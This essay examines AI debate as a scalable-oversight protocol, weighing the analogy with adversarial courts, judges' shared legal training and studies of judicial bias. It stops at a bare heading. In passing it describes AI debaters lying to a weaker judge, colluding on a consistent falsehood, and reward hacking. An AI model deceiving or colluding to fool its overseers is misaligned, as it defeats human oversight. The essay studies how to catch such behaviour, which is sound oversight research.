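# Shared legal training as a condition of adversarial courts, and what it implies for AI debate

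## Courts, AI debate and what a judge must share with the debaters

In adversarial adjudication, opposing sides present their cases to a neutral decision-maker. Courts in common-law countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, work this way. AI debate is a proposal to supervise AI systems in a similar way, with two systems arguing for their answers before a human or machine judge who picks the winner. Researchers class it under scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) ranks debate as the leading scalable oversight protocol.

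AI debate is easy to picture because it resembles a courtroom, but the resemblance may also make people too confident that it will work. Judges and advocates have had much the same legal training, whereas an AI system and its human judge may share nothing comparable.

### Who decides what in a trial

When a man is tried for murder after a shooting, a prosecutor argues that he is guilty and a defence lawyer argues that he is not. Each is a "zealous advocate", someone who tries to win by any strategy the rules permit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares this system with AI debate and gives the usual justification for adversarial courts, that the best evidence for each side is more likely to reach whoever decides if each side has an advocate.

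A jury usually decides questions of fact, such as whether the man fired the gun and whether he meant to. The judge decides questions of law, such as what counts as murder. A question of law concerns principles that could apply to other cases, according to the encyclopedia entry *Question of Law*, whereas whether this man fired this gun matters only in his own case. In a mixed question, the facts and the rule are both clear, and the dispute is over whether those facts satisfy that rule. When an American federal judge sits without a jury, the judge finds the facts, determines which law applies and applies it, as *Not Shaken Not Stirred* (2026), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains.

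A judge is better placed to assess claims about the law than claims about the facts. Unlike the defendant, the judge was not at the scene. But the judge has usually practised law and ruled on it for years, and can often tell that an advocate is misstating a precedent before the other side objects.

Jurors know neither the events nor the law, so courts limit what they hear. American evidence law lets a judge keep relevant evidence from the jury if the danger of misleading or prejudicing jurors substantially outweighs the evidence's value. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, traces many of the other exclusions to the same worry that fact-finders can make mistakes. So even when laypeople decide a case, a judge with the same training as the advocates controls which arguments they hear.

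### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic protocol. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

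"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. If the debate ended there, the judge would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can weigh each point as it comes up. The debate continues until one agent can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. These debates take place during training. Afterwards, a user can simply take an agent's opening answer, on the theory that an agent used to a strong opponent will not open with something it cannot defend.

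The scheme rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. The reward is zero-sum so that Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. If designers rewarded both agents for seeming honest, the pair could settle on a consistent falsehood, and the designers would have no independent test of honesty to catch them with.

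A debate can also shrink a dispute that is too big for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. The judge does not want to count them, so Alice must also say how many are below 50. She correctly says 15, which commits her to 11 between 50 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half. Alice must then split that range in the same way, Bob again points to the half with the error, and after at most seven rounds she is defending a single number, perhaps 99, which the judge can check by dividing it by 3.

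Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for ranges too large to count by hand. Each round halves the remaining range, so twenty rounds reduce a million numbers to one, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. They support the example with a theorem about how much a limited judge could decide if both agents played perfectly. Breaking a claim into smaller claims that together support it is called decomposition, and it is the best reason to think that a judge can be much weaker than the debaters. But it only works if the debate ends in a claim the judge can check. For example, debate cannot usefully settle how a coin landed if the debaters saw it but the judge never will.

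### Common ground

Philosophers of language call the background that judges and advocates share common ground. According to Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, to presuppose something is to take it for granted as background among the people talking. His simplest model of that background is common belief, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. For arguments before a judge, a looser definition is enough. Common ground is what the participants know, and know that the others know, so that nobody has to argue for it.

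The psychologist Herbert Clark explained how strangers can have so much common ground. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses his distinction between personal common ground, which particular people build through shared experience, and communal common ground, which comes with belonging to a group. Two paediatricians who have never met can talk as paediatricians once each knows what the other does, and doctors can say "myocardial infarction" to one another without explaining it.

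The judges and practising lawyers of a legal system are a community in this sense. An advocate who objects that a statement is hearsay uses one word to invoke a definition, a list of exceptions and a good deal of doctrine, meaning legal rules, precedents and accepted ways of applying them. The judge already knows all of it, and the advocate knows this.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science, judged by a layperson. The judge picked the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. For the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout. In court, an advocate who shares the judge's training can usually guess how the judge will interpret a sentence,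 and so which sentences need more explanation.

### The argument

All this supports an argument against drawing much comfort from the courts.

1. Adversarial courts work partly because bench and bar have common ground: the same law, the same vocabulary and the same idea of what counts as an argument.
2. On questions of law, the judge is often at least the parties' equal.
3. AI debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters.
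4. So the success of adversarial courts is weak evidence that AI debate will work.

Few people would dispute step 3. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which one superhuman system points out the flaws in another's output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers AI systems that act for reasons humans would not understand by default, and relies on the debaters to make those reasons understandable. Its example is a contract several thousand pages long, in which a second system finds a flaw in a few lines that a person can then judge quickly. This is a good example, but an easy one for debate, because the person can read a contract.

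Steps 1 and 2 are easier to attack. On questions of fact the judge is not the parties' equal, and courts regularly put scientific disputes before people with no scientific training. When Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy, they singled out experts explaining details to judges or juries who know nothing of the field. A defender of debate can therefore say that the argument focuses on the wrong part of the trial. One reply is that untrained jurors depend on a judge who shares the advocates' training and decides what the jurors may hear. How good that reply is depends on how well courts do when the decider lacks the concepts in dispute, which is an empirical question.

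A second defence is that debate may not need courts as a precedent at all. Irving and colleagues list differences between their game and a lawsuit. No agent has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, though many later experiments assign sides to test whether a lying debater gets caught. An agent can also win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's points, so the debate can follow a single line of dispute instead of covering the whole case. Step 4 removes one reason for confidence in debate, but it doesn't count against debate succeeding for reasons like these.

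Other comparisons of courts with debate have focused on different problems. Michael and colleagues collect the standard complaints about adversarial litigation: advocates differ in skill, prosecutors have more money than the defence, each side holds back evidence to ambush the other, and trials are so long and costly that people bargain to avoid them. They suggest that putting the same model on both sides would remove the differences in skill and in access to information. A lack of shared training is not among the complaints, and using the same model would not fix it, because the common ground between two copies of a model does not help the judge.

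### Three ways for a judge to be weaker

"Weaker" can mean several things, and the argument above is much stronger for some of them than for others.

In an information gap, the debaters have seen facts or documents that the judge has not seen but would understand. Michael and colleagues had debaters read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long and asked the judge a question about it. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Giving the judge the story and time to read it would have closed the gap.

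In a capability gap, the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, but the judge can follow the terms they use. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate little-known scientific and technological developments before laypeople, with no documents hidden from anyone. One question was whether an accident in 2000 that affected the future of supersonic aircraft involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A layperson may well not know the answer but can understand the question.

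In a concept gap, the debaters' reasons depend on ideas for which the judge has no equivalent. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and the other, Bob, says that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of these words mean, and reading the whole proof would not help. The DeepMind paper describes a harder version, in which an AI system acts on a concept that it learned from experience and that cannot be described succinctly in ordinary language.

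Experimenters have relied on the information gap because it is easy to build. AI systems were mostly weaker than people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The DeepMind paper notes that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas the real gap will probably include reasoning and persuasiveness. Using a weaker model as the judge captures more of this gap, but the model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The type of gap affects results, since debate's advantage in the reading experiments weakens once the judge can see the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this suggests some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking claims better.

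Machine judges may have the shared training that, on this argument, AI debate lacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback in place of human feedback, used a weaker model to judge a stronger one with a similar architecture and similar training data. The two models are a little like graduates of the same law school, one much cleverer than the other. The study warns that a human overseeing a superhuman system may meet qualitatively different failures. If shared training were decisive, machine judges ought to do better than human ones, but Carro and colleagues report the reverse in the title of their paper, at least for judges who start with mistaken beliefs.

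Courts deal with information gaps every day; that is what witnesses are for. Legal training, by contrast, is largely a stock of concepts, so the argument from shared training bites hardest on the concept gap. The eight cases that follow, four from courts and four from AI and mathematics, cover the gaps unevenly:

| Case | Who judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals argued by trained lawyers | Judges who know the law as well as counsel do | Almost none on the law, which makes this the baseline |
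| Litigants without lawyers | A judge who knows the law, hearing a party who does not | Concept gap in reverse |
| Judges interpreting patents | Lawyers by training, ruling on technical language | Concept gap within a question of law |
| Rival scientific experts in court | Judges and jurors without the science | Concept gap on a question of fact |
| Human debates on physics questions | People with less expertise than the debaters | Capability gap |
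| Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges | Laypeople and weaker models | Information gap in some, capability gap in others |
| Can a judge rule on concepts it does not have? | An idealised judge | Concept gap, in theory |
| Mathematical proofs checked by computer | A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language | Concept gap at its widest |

A judge and the person arguing a case can lack common ground because of gaps in either one's knowledge. When a litigant has no lawyer, for example, the judge has every concept the case needs, but the litigant may not know which facts are legally relevant.

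## Appeals argued by trained lawyers

Judges and advocates have the most common ground in an appeal on a question of law. There is no jury or witnesses, and lawyers argue before other lawyers about what a rule means. They agree on a great deal before the argument starts, as an American case about bottles of water shows.

### From trial to appeal

In February 2008 Daniel Millis, a volunteer with the aid group No More Deaths, left gallon bottles of drinking water on trails in the Buenos Aires National Wildlife Refuge in Arizona, on the Mexican border. Migrants were dying of exposure in the desert, and the water was for them. Officers cited him under a federal waste-disposal regulation that bans "the littering, disposing, or dumping in any manner" of garbage, sewage, rocks and other debris on a refuge.

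At his trial, which had no jury, Millis admitted leaving the bottles and argued that humanitarian aid is never a crime. The magistrate judge found him guilty and suspended his sentence. Millis appealed to the district court with a more lawyerly argument, that leaving purified water on a refuge does not break this particular regulation. He lost again. He then appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which decided *United States v. Millis* in 2010.

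By the time of the appeal, the dispute was much smaller. At trial, witnesses had disagreed about which bottles an officer had told the volunteers to pick up. The appeal judges recorded both versions and did not choose between them, because the answer did not affect their decision. An appeal court works from the trial record and hears no new evidence. A party normally has to raise a point in the lower court to rely on it later, which limits the arguments as well as the facts.

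The standard of review then determines how much weight the appeal judges give to the decision below. They usually defer to the trial judge, who saw the witnesses, on questions of fact, but they decide questions of law afresh ("de novo"). Deciding law afresh makes sense if an appeal judge can read a regulation at least as well as anyone else in the case. Millis conceded the facts, so only questions of law remained.

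The judges also agreed about what could count as a reason, and nobody had to argue for the principles they shared. All three assumed that words in a regulation have their ordinary meaning, that dictionaries are evidence of that meaning, and that a court should read a regulation alongside the ones around it. They also accepted the rule of lenity, under which a defendant gets the benefit of the doubt if a criminal provision is still ambiguous after all of that.

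Judge Sidney Thomas, writing for the majority, found it unclear whether a sealed bottle of clean water, meant for someone to drink, was garbage, which his dictionary defined as food waste or "discarded or useless material". This regulation did not have to cover everything that a person might leave on the refuge, because others dealt with abandoned property and with special permits, and the government admitted that it had granted permits for water drums there. Thomas applied the rule of lenity and reversed the conviction, adding that Millis could probably have been charged under one of the other regulations.

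Judge Jay Bybee dissented, using the same tools as the majority. The majority described the government's case as a claim that the bottles were garbage. Bybee thought "littering" was the more important word, and he also cited a dictionary. He pointed out that a leaflet with a valuable message is still litter when someone throws it in the street. He accepted the rule of lenity but thought it required a "grievous" ambiguity. He also relied on *Standard Oil*, a 1966 Supreme Court decision holding that usable oil became "refuse" once it had spilled into a river. The majority answered in a footnote that the law in *Standard Oil* covered refuse of any kind whatever, while the refuge regulation was narrower.

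Of the five judges who ruled on Millis's conduct, three would have convicted him, but the other two were the majority on the final panel.

The appeal narrowed much as the debate about prime numbers did, but that debate ended with something the judge could check. The appeal came down to the word "garbage", and the judges disagreed about it even though they had the same training, the same facts and the same list of acceptable arguments. Their shared training let them see exactly where they disagreed, and it let Thomas answer Bybee's best precedent in a few sentences, but it did not give them a test that would settle the matter.

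### Telling the court about bad precedents

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, limits how zealously American lawyers can advocate for their clients. A lawyer who knows of a controlling authority directly against the client must tell the court about it if the other side has not. The lawyer can still argue that the precedent does not apply, as Thomas did with *Standard Oil*.

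Parties in an adversarial system are freer to hold back facts than law, because no general duty of this kind applies to facts. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence, but a defence lawyer does not have to volunteer that the client owns a gun.

The duty to disclose controlling adverse precedent depends on common ground. Lawyers broadly agree on what makes a precedent controlling and adverse, so a lawyer can know when the duty applies. Judges also do their own research, so a lawyer who ignores the duty may get caught. Laurance Hyde, then chief justice of Missouri, wrote in a 1962 *Comment* that judges had to do research beyond the briefs in almost every case.

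In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, only the opponent points out what a debater has left out. Designers could add a rule requiring debaters to disclose the strongest considerations against their own answers. This would help a judge who only lacked information, but a judge with a concept gap often could not tell whether a debater had obeyed the rule.

### What keeps courts steady

Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, spent much of his career asking why court decisions can be predicted. Around 1930 he was a leading legal realist, one of the scholars who doubted that rules on paper explained judges' decisions. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he defended appeal courts against lawyers who had lost confidence in them. He listed fourteen "steadying factors" that made decisions "reckonable", meaning predictable enough for a practising lawyer to work with.

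Covell (2000), in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*, reviews Llewellyn's steadying factors, three of which concern what judges and lawyers have in common. Judges are "law-conditioned" people, whose training and experience lead them to see issues, and what matters in them, as American lawyers do. They decide within a body of doctrine that settles the easy cases and guides the hard ones. They also handle that doctrine with known techniques, so a lawyer can tell a normal reading of a precedent from an eccentric one.

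Millis's case also had a "frozen" record, issues that lawyers had narrowed and phrased in advance, opposing argument by trained counsel, and a decision by a group. The remaining factors concern the institution, such as published opinions, job security and the pressure that judicial office puts on judges. This list is somewhat encouraging for AI debate, because designers could copy the fixed record, the written reasons and the panel of judges without teaching the judges any new concepts. Phrasing the issues in advance would be harder to copy, because somebody has to know which phrasing is fair.

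Llewellyn did not think that these factors made law mechanical. *A Study of "The Common Law Tradition"* (Becht, 1962) points out that almost every factor comes with a "per contra" section about what weakens it. Doctrine often supports a decision either way, and judges sometimes react to facts that are not in the record. Llewellyn counted sixty-four techniques for dealing with an earlier case, thirty-two of them ways of following it, and called the list incomplete. He thought a precedent usually guides or presses a court and only occasionally dictates the result. In a sample of Illinois cases, he found thirty-nine plain citations of earlier cases as authority and fifteen uses of any other technique.

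Llewellyn's evidence that courts reach sensible and predictable results was weaker, because he read decisions and reported that they made sense. In *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways*, a critique from the same 1962 symposium, Cohen objected that this was hindsight. A better test would be to describe cases to lawyers before the courts had ruled, ask them to predict the outcomes, and compare their predictions with the rulings. Cohen wondered how many lawyers would have predicted *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York decision that American law students still read.

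### Why arguments need standards

We can also ask what judges and advocates must share by asking what an argument before a judge is for. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was special because of how the parties take part in it. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) observes that a judge at a livestock fair must be impartial but need not hear arguments from the farmers. A judge hearing a case, unlike a voter at a political speech, may not fall asleep while a lawyer is speaking. In court, the parties have a guaranteed chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and Fuller thinks the proceeding becomes a farce if the decision does not even pretend to be rational.

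A reasoned argument needs a principle to appeal to. In Fuller's example, someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or making a threat, but someone who says "Give that to me, I have a right to it" is claiming that there is some principle by which others can test that right. The speaker could be any party to a lawsuit, and the judge has to test the claim.

It seems to follow that the judge needs to know the principle too, or at least be able to recognise it. Suppose Millis's lawyer had argued from the rule of lenity before a judge who had never heard of it. The judge could look the rule up, or ask the other side whether it was genuine. But a judge who could not understand the answer would have to decide which side to trust instead of assessing the argument.

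Fuller also describes "polycentric", or many-centred, disputes, which courts handle badly even when everyone involved has the same training. In his example, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which. If one museum received the Renoir, it might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Who should get each painting depends on who gets the others, so the two sides have no single issue to argue about.

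This is also a problem for decomposition. A debate about primes can focus on the numbers above 50 because the numbers below 50 have no effect on them. With the paintings, the judge cannot examine one part of the dispute while holding the others fixed. Fuller thought that nearly all cases were polycentric to some degree. In *Millis*, Bybee objected that if bottles of water were not garbage, people could leave sleeping bags, clothes and shoes on the refuge, and Thomas replied in another footnote that other regulations might well prohibit this. Fuller suggests that courts can deal with such side effects gradually if they are willing to reformulate their precedents as new cases come up.

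### Does legal training make judges more neutral?

Cohen wanted harder evidence than Llewellyn had offered, and a later experiment provides some. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They asked everyone to imagine being a judge and rule on two cases. Each case depended on an ambiguous law, and in each they varied a detail that should have made no legal difference.

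The first case, Littering, closely resembles *Millis*. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and the question was whether they had deposited "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves.

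In the second case, Disclosure, a police officer had leaked confidential information and said he had not known this was illegal. The statute punished officials who "knowingly" violated the ban. Participants had to decide whether an official had to know about the ban itself or only that the information was confidential. In one version, the officer had warned a family-planning centre, which gave out information about abortion, that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned a religious centre, which counselled women on alternatives to abortion, about an applicant from a pro-choice group.

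After the cases, participants answered four questions that placed their values on two scales, one from respect for hierarchy to support for equality and the other from individualism to belief in collective responsibility. The researchers could then see whether people interpreted the same words differently when the result would please their own side.

Members of the public reached different conclusions depending on their values and who the defendants were. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found a violation when the defendants were aid workers, but only 41% did when the defendants were building the fence. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the pattern was reversed, with 52% finding a violation by the aid workers and 74% by the fence builders. Judges and lawyers showed no such pattern. Clear majorities of them found no violation in Littering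 and a violation in Disclosure, whichever version they read.

The table gives the researchers' estimates of the bias. Each figure is how many percentage points more likely someone was to find a violation when that result suited their values, with the 95% margin of error.

| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
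| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The margins of error are wide, so the study can rule out a large bias more confidently than a small one. The judges' results fit no bias twenty times better than a ten-point bias, but less than three times better than a five-point bias. The lawyers' data were not enough to distinguish no bias from a five-point bias. The best estimate is that the students were about half as biased as the public.

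Kahan and colleagues also asked all participants how serious they thought various risks were, including global warming and the legalisation of marijuana. The judges and lawyers divided along the same cultural lines as the public, and just as sharply. Whatever protected them from this division when they read a statute did not extend to their views of these risks.

This suggests that the protection did not come from general intelligence or carefulness. Judges score well above average on a standard test of reflective thinking, but in earlier studies the people who reasoned most carefully were the most polarised about issues like climate change. Kahan's team attributes the result to what Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to notice which features of a case matter. They compare it to strong chess players' ability to see at a glance which positions are promising. If they are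 right, a clever and conscientious judge from outside the field is a poor substitute for a trained one, at least when the question is politically charged. That would make it less likely that capable laypeople could judge AI debates on any subject just by being careful.

However, participants in the study decided alone, from short written descriptions, with no advocates arguing the two sides. So the experiment is evidence about legal training, but not much about whether training and adversarial argument work well together.

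### Agreeing and being right

The two problems had no official answers. Kahan's team chose wording that dictionaries and grammar could not settle, so they measured consistency, though they refer at one point to the answer that lawyers and judges "recognize as correct". Treating agreement as correctness may be reasonable for law, since what a statute means depends partly on how competent judges read it, but it would not be for a claim about chemistry. The lawyers' agreement was also incomplete. Between 25% and 40% of the lawyers in the groups compared found a violation in Littering, depending on their values and the version they read.

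The study could also detect only biases that divided people with different values. A prejudice shared by every judge would have looked like consensus. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges a medical marijuana case in which the defendant was either a married accountant with three children or an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Judges were more willing to accept the accountant's medical papers, and their politics made no difference. Kahan's team replies that the papers were different. The accountant had bone cancer, while the younger man had occasional mild seizures that his papers described as not debilitating, and the law required a serious condition. This is a good answer for that case, but the team's method still could not detect a prejudice that all the judges shared.

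Experiments by Holger Spamann, a professor at Harvard Law School, are more worrying for anyone who thinks that doctrine constrains judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at an international tribunal, with briefs from both sides on a single point of law. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured one side, and they varied legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

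The sample of thirty-two judges was small and the precedent was weak by design, so Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges received a precedent that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him, and its effect was barely detectable. The judges' use of the documents and their written reasons varied by country, but there was no general difference between common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to have more force, and civil-law countries.

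One possible defence of doctrine is that these judges were applying international criminal law, which most of them had presumably never practised, and their situation sense may not extend to it. But in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They found at best weak evidence that the applicable law affected the decision. Unlike the 2016 study, theirs also found no sign that judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

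These results are compatible with the study by Kahan's team. Judges may agree with one another because they have learned to see cases in a similar way, and the precedents they cite may influence them less than their opinions imply. This would fit Llewellyn's claim that an opinion accurately describes how the judge decided "only by happenstance". But it would be a problem for adversarial adjudication as a model for AI debate, because opposing lawyers spend much of their effort citing and disputing authorities. If those authorities have little effect, it is less clear what the lawyers' arguments add to the judge's training.

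Common ground can also include mistakes. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes an experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their opinions. The articles may have been accurate, but an error in one of them could have reached both advocates and the judge, and each would then have seemed to confirm what the others believed. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to expose each other's mistakes, but they are less likely to notice one they all learned from the same source. The same is true of two copies of an AI model.

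### Rules or habits

The designers of a debate system may or may not be able to give an untrained judge the common ground that lawyers share, depending on what that common ground consists of. Owen Fiss and Stanley Fish argued about this in the *Stanford Law Review* in the 1980s. Fiss, a law professor, wrote in "Objectivity and Interpretation" (1982) that judges are not free to read a text as they like, because "disciplining rules" determine which materials are relevant and how much weight they get. The rules have authority because a community of interpreters accepts them, and other lawyers can use them to say that a judge has made a mistake.

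Fish, a literary scholar, replied in "Fish v. Fiss" (1984) that rules cannot constrain judges, because a rule is another text that somebody has to interpret. He imagined a coach who tells a novice basketball player to take only good shots, and explains that a good shot is one taken close to the basket with a clear view. In the last seconds of a game, with the team one point behind, the novice gets the ball in a crowd of defenders and holds it until the buzzer because he doesn't have a good shot. An experienced player would have known that any shot was a good one by then. Fish thought judges were constrained instead by what they had absorbed through long practice, which they could not write down in full for a beginner.

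Fiss's and Fish's positions are closer than they sound, since both rely on a trained community. But if Fiss is right, a good enough handbook might help an untrained judge a great deal, whereas Fish's view implies that it will fail in just those unusual cases where the judge most needs it.

The experiments fit Fish's view a little better. The law students in the study by Kahan's team had all finished at least one semester, so they had learned some of the rules, but they still seem to have been about half as biased as the public. This is not decisive, because students know fewer rules than judges do. In the car accident experiment, Klerman and Spamann compared a rule, which sets a fixed test, with a standard, which leaves more to judgment. They found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more.

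In an AI debate, a judge told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing can do so well enough when the question is about holidays. When the question is in a field the judge has never studied, the instruction may not help much, because following it requires knowing which statements are true and useful.

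## Litigants without lawyers

Lawyers argued both sides of *Millis* on appeal, but in many American cases one side has no lawyer, because people may represent themselves and often cannot afford a lawyer. Tahk (2023) reports that 28% of the cases filed in federal district courts between 1999 and 2018 had at least one party without a lawyer. In some state courts the figure is between 70% and 98%.

In these cases the judge knows far more law than one of the parties, but this helps that party less than one might expect.

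### Reading generously

In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), an Illinois prisoner sued after officials put him in solitary confinement for hitting another inmate on the head with a shovel. He wrote his own complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, saying that the disciplinary process was unfair and that sleeping on the cell floor with only blankets had aggravated an old foot injury. The lower courts dismissed it before he could offer any evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because it held his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers" and could not be sure that he had no case.

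William Erickson, a Colorado prisoner, was being treated for hepatitis C when officials found a missing syringe in a bin, modified as if for illegal drugs. They blamed him and stopped his treatment, which he might not have been able to restart for eighteen months. His complaint said that this was endangering his life. An appeals court found the complaint too vague because he had not identified any harm beyond what the disease was already doing to him. In *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that he had said enough. A complaint needs only a short and plain statement of the claim, and at this stage a judge must assume that its facts are true. A judge should also read it liberally if its author had no lawyer.

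Reading a complaint liberally only helps it survive a motion to dismiss. Haines won a chance to offer proof, but the justices expressed no view on whether he was right. The Court also left open whether Erickson's case should fail for some other reason.

The effect of liberal construction also depends on the judge. Edlich (2024) points out that the district court said it had construed Erickson's complaint liberally, yet dismissed it. After what it called a "close reading", the court decided that hepatitis C, rather than the lack of treatment, had caused his harm. The Supreme Court has never defined how generous a liberal reading has to be.

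### Who may raise a point of law

Under an old maxim, the court knows the law (*iura novit curia*). The parties bring the facts, and the judge can apply the right legal rule even if nobody has mentioned it. In *Kamen v. Kemper* (1991), a shareholder had sued on a fund's behalf without first asking its directors to act, and she did not raise state law until her reply brief. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the delay did not matter. Once an issue is properly before a court, the court can decide which law governs it and what that law means, whatever theories the parties have offered.

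The principle of party presentation, by contrast, leaves the parties to decide what the dispute is about and the court to rule on what they argue. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, charged clients more than $6,000 each for applications that she knew could not get them legal residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, her lawyer argued that the law did not cover what she did and that, if it did, it violated her own right to free speech.

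The Ninth Circuit, which had also decided *Millis*, was more interested in another question. It invited three outside organisations to argue that the law was invalid because it might punish other people's speech, such as a grandmother's plea to her grandchild to stay in the country. It gave them twenty minutes of argument and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer ten, then struck the law down. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back to be decided on arguments closer to the ones Sineneng-Smith had made.

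These decisions are compatible, at least in principle. Kamen had asked whether she could bypass the directors, and the judges only needed the right rule for answering her, whereas the Ninth Circuit brought in a new question. But it can be hard to tell a new question from a new theory about an old one. Justice Ginsburg, writing in *Sineneng-Smith*, called party presentation "supple, not ironclad" and noted that courts have usually departed from it in criminal cases to protect people without lawyers. Her own reliance on the principle is slightly awkward because, according to *Welcome to the Party, Pal*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, the briefs had hardly mentioned it.

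The best argument for letting judges apply law that nobody argued is that a statute means the same thing even if both lawyers overlooked a section of it. The court's reading will also affect people who had no say in the case. *Party presentation* (Little, 2025) adds an argument from fairness. Lawyers differ in skill and money, laypeople have no training, and judges have always kept some power to step in when a serious error is about to produce an unjust result.

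The main argument on the other side is that the losing party should have had a chance to answer the argument that decided the case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a juror in a murder trial had visited the crime scene on his own. The trial court dismissed him, and the remaining eleven jurors convicted Jeremiah Sweeney. Sweeney later claimed only that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on a much broader ground, a combination of failures by juror, judge and lawyer, which Maryland had never had a chance to contest. The justices reversed, writing that courts call balls and strikes but "don't get a turn at bat". In *Margolin v. NAIJ*, decided in May 2026, the Court reversed the Fourth Circuit again and said that party presentation distinguishes adversarial justice from the inquisitorial kind, in which judges direct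 the inquiry.

Little thinks the *Sweeney* opinion was far too rigid, but agrees that the Fourth Circuit should have asked the state about its new theory. The sensible compromise seems to be for a judge who spots a missed point of law to raise it and let both sides respond before relying on it.

Judges have long complained about having to find such points for themselves. Hyde, the Missouri chief justice, thought lawyers would be surprised by how much research judges did beyond the briefs. He also repeated an objection by Arthur Vanderbilt, chief justice of New Jersey, that a judge who makes up for a lawyer's shortcomings is doing someone else's work, and doing it without hearing the opposing lawyer's response to the results.

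Haseltine, a practising lawyer, wondered in *The Pursuit of Reckonability* how widely judges should read. He thought it would be strange to let a judge use an undergraduate textbook from twenty years earlier but not the latest book on the subject. He meant general background, such as how an industry works, not the facts of the case. The juror at Sweeney's trial did with the facts roughly what Hyde did with the law, and was removed from the jury for it.

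### Winning and losing

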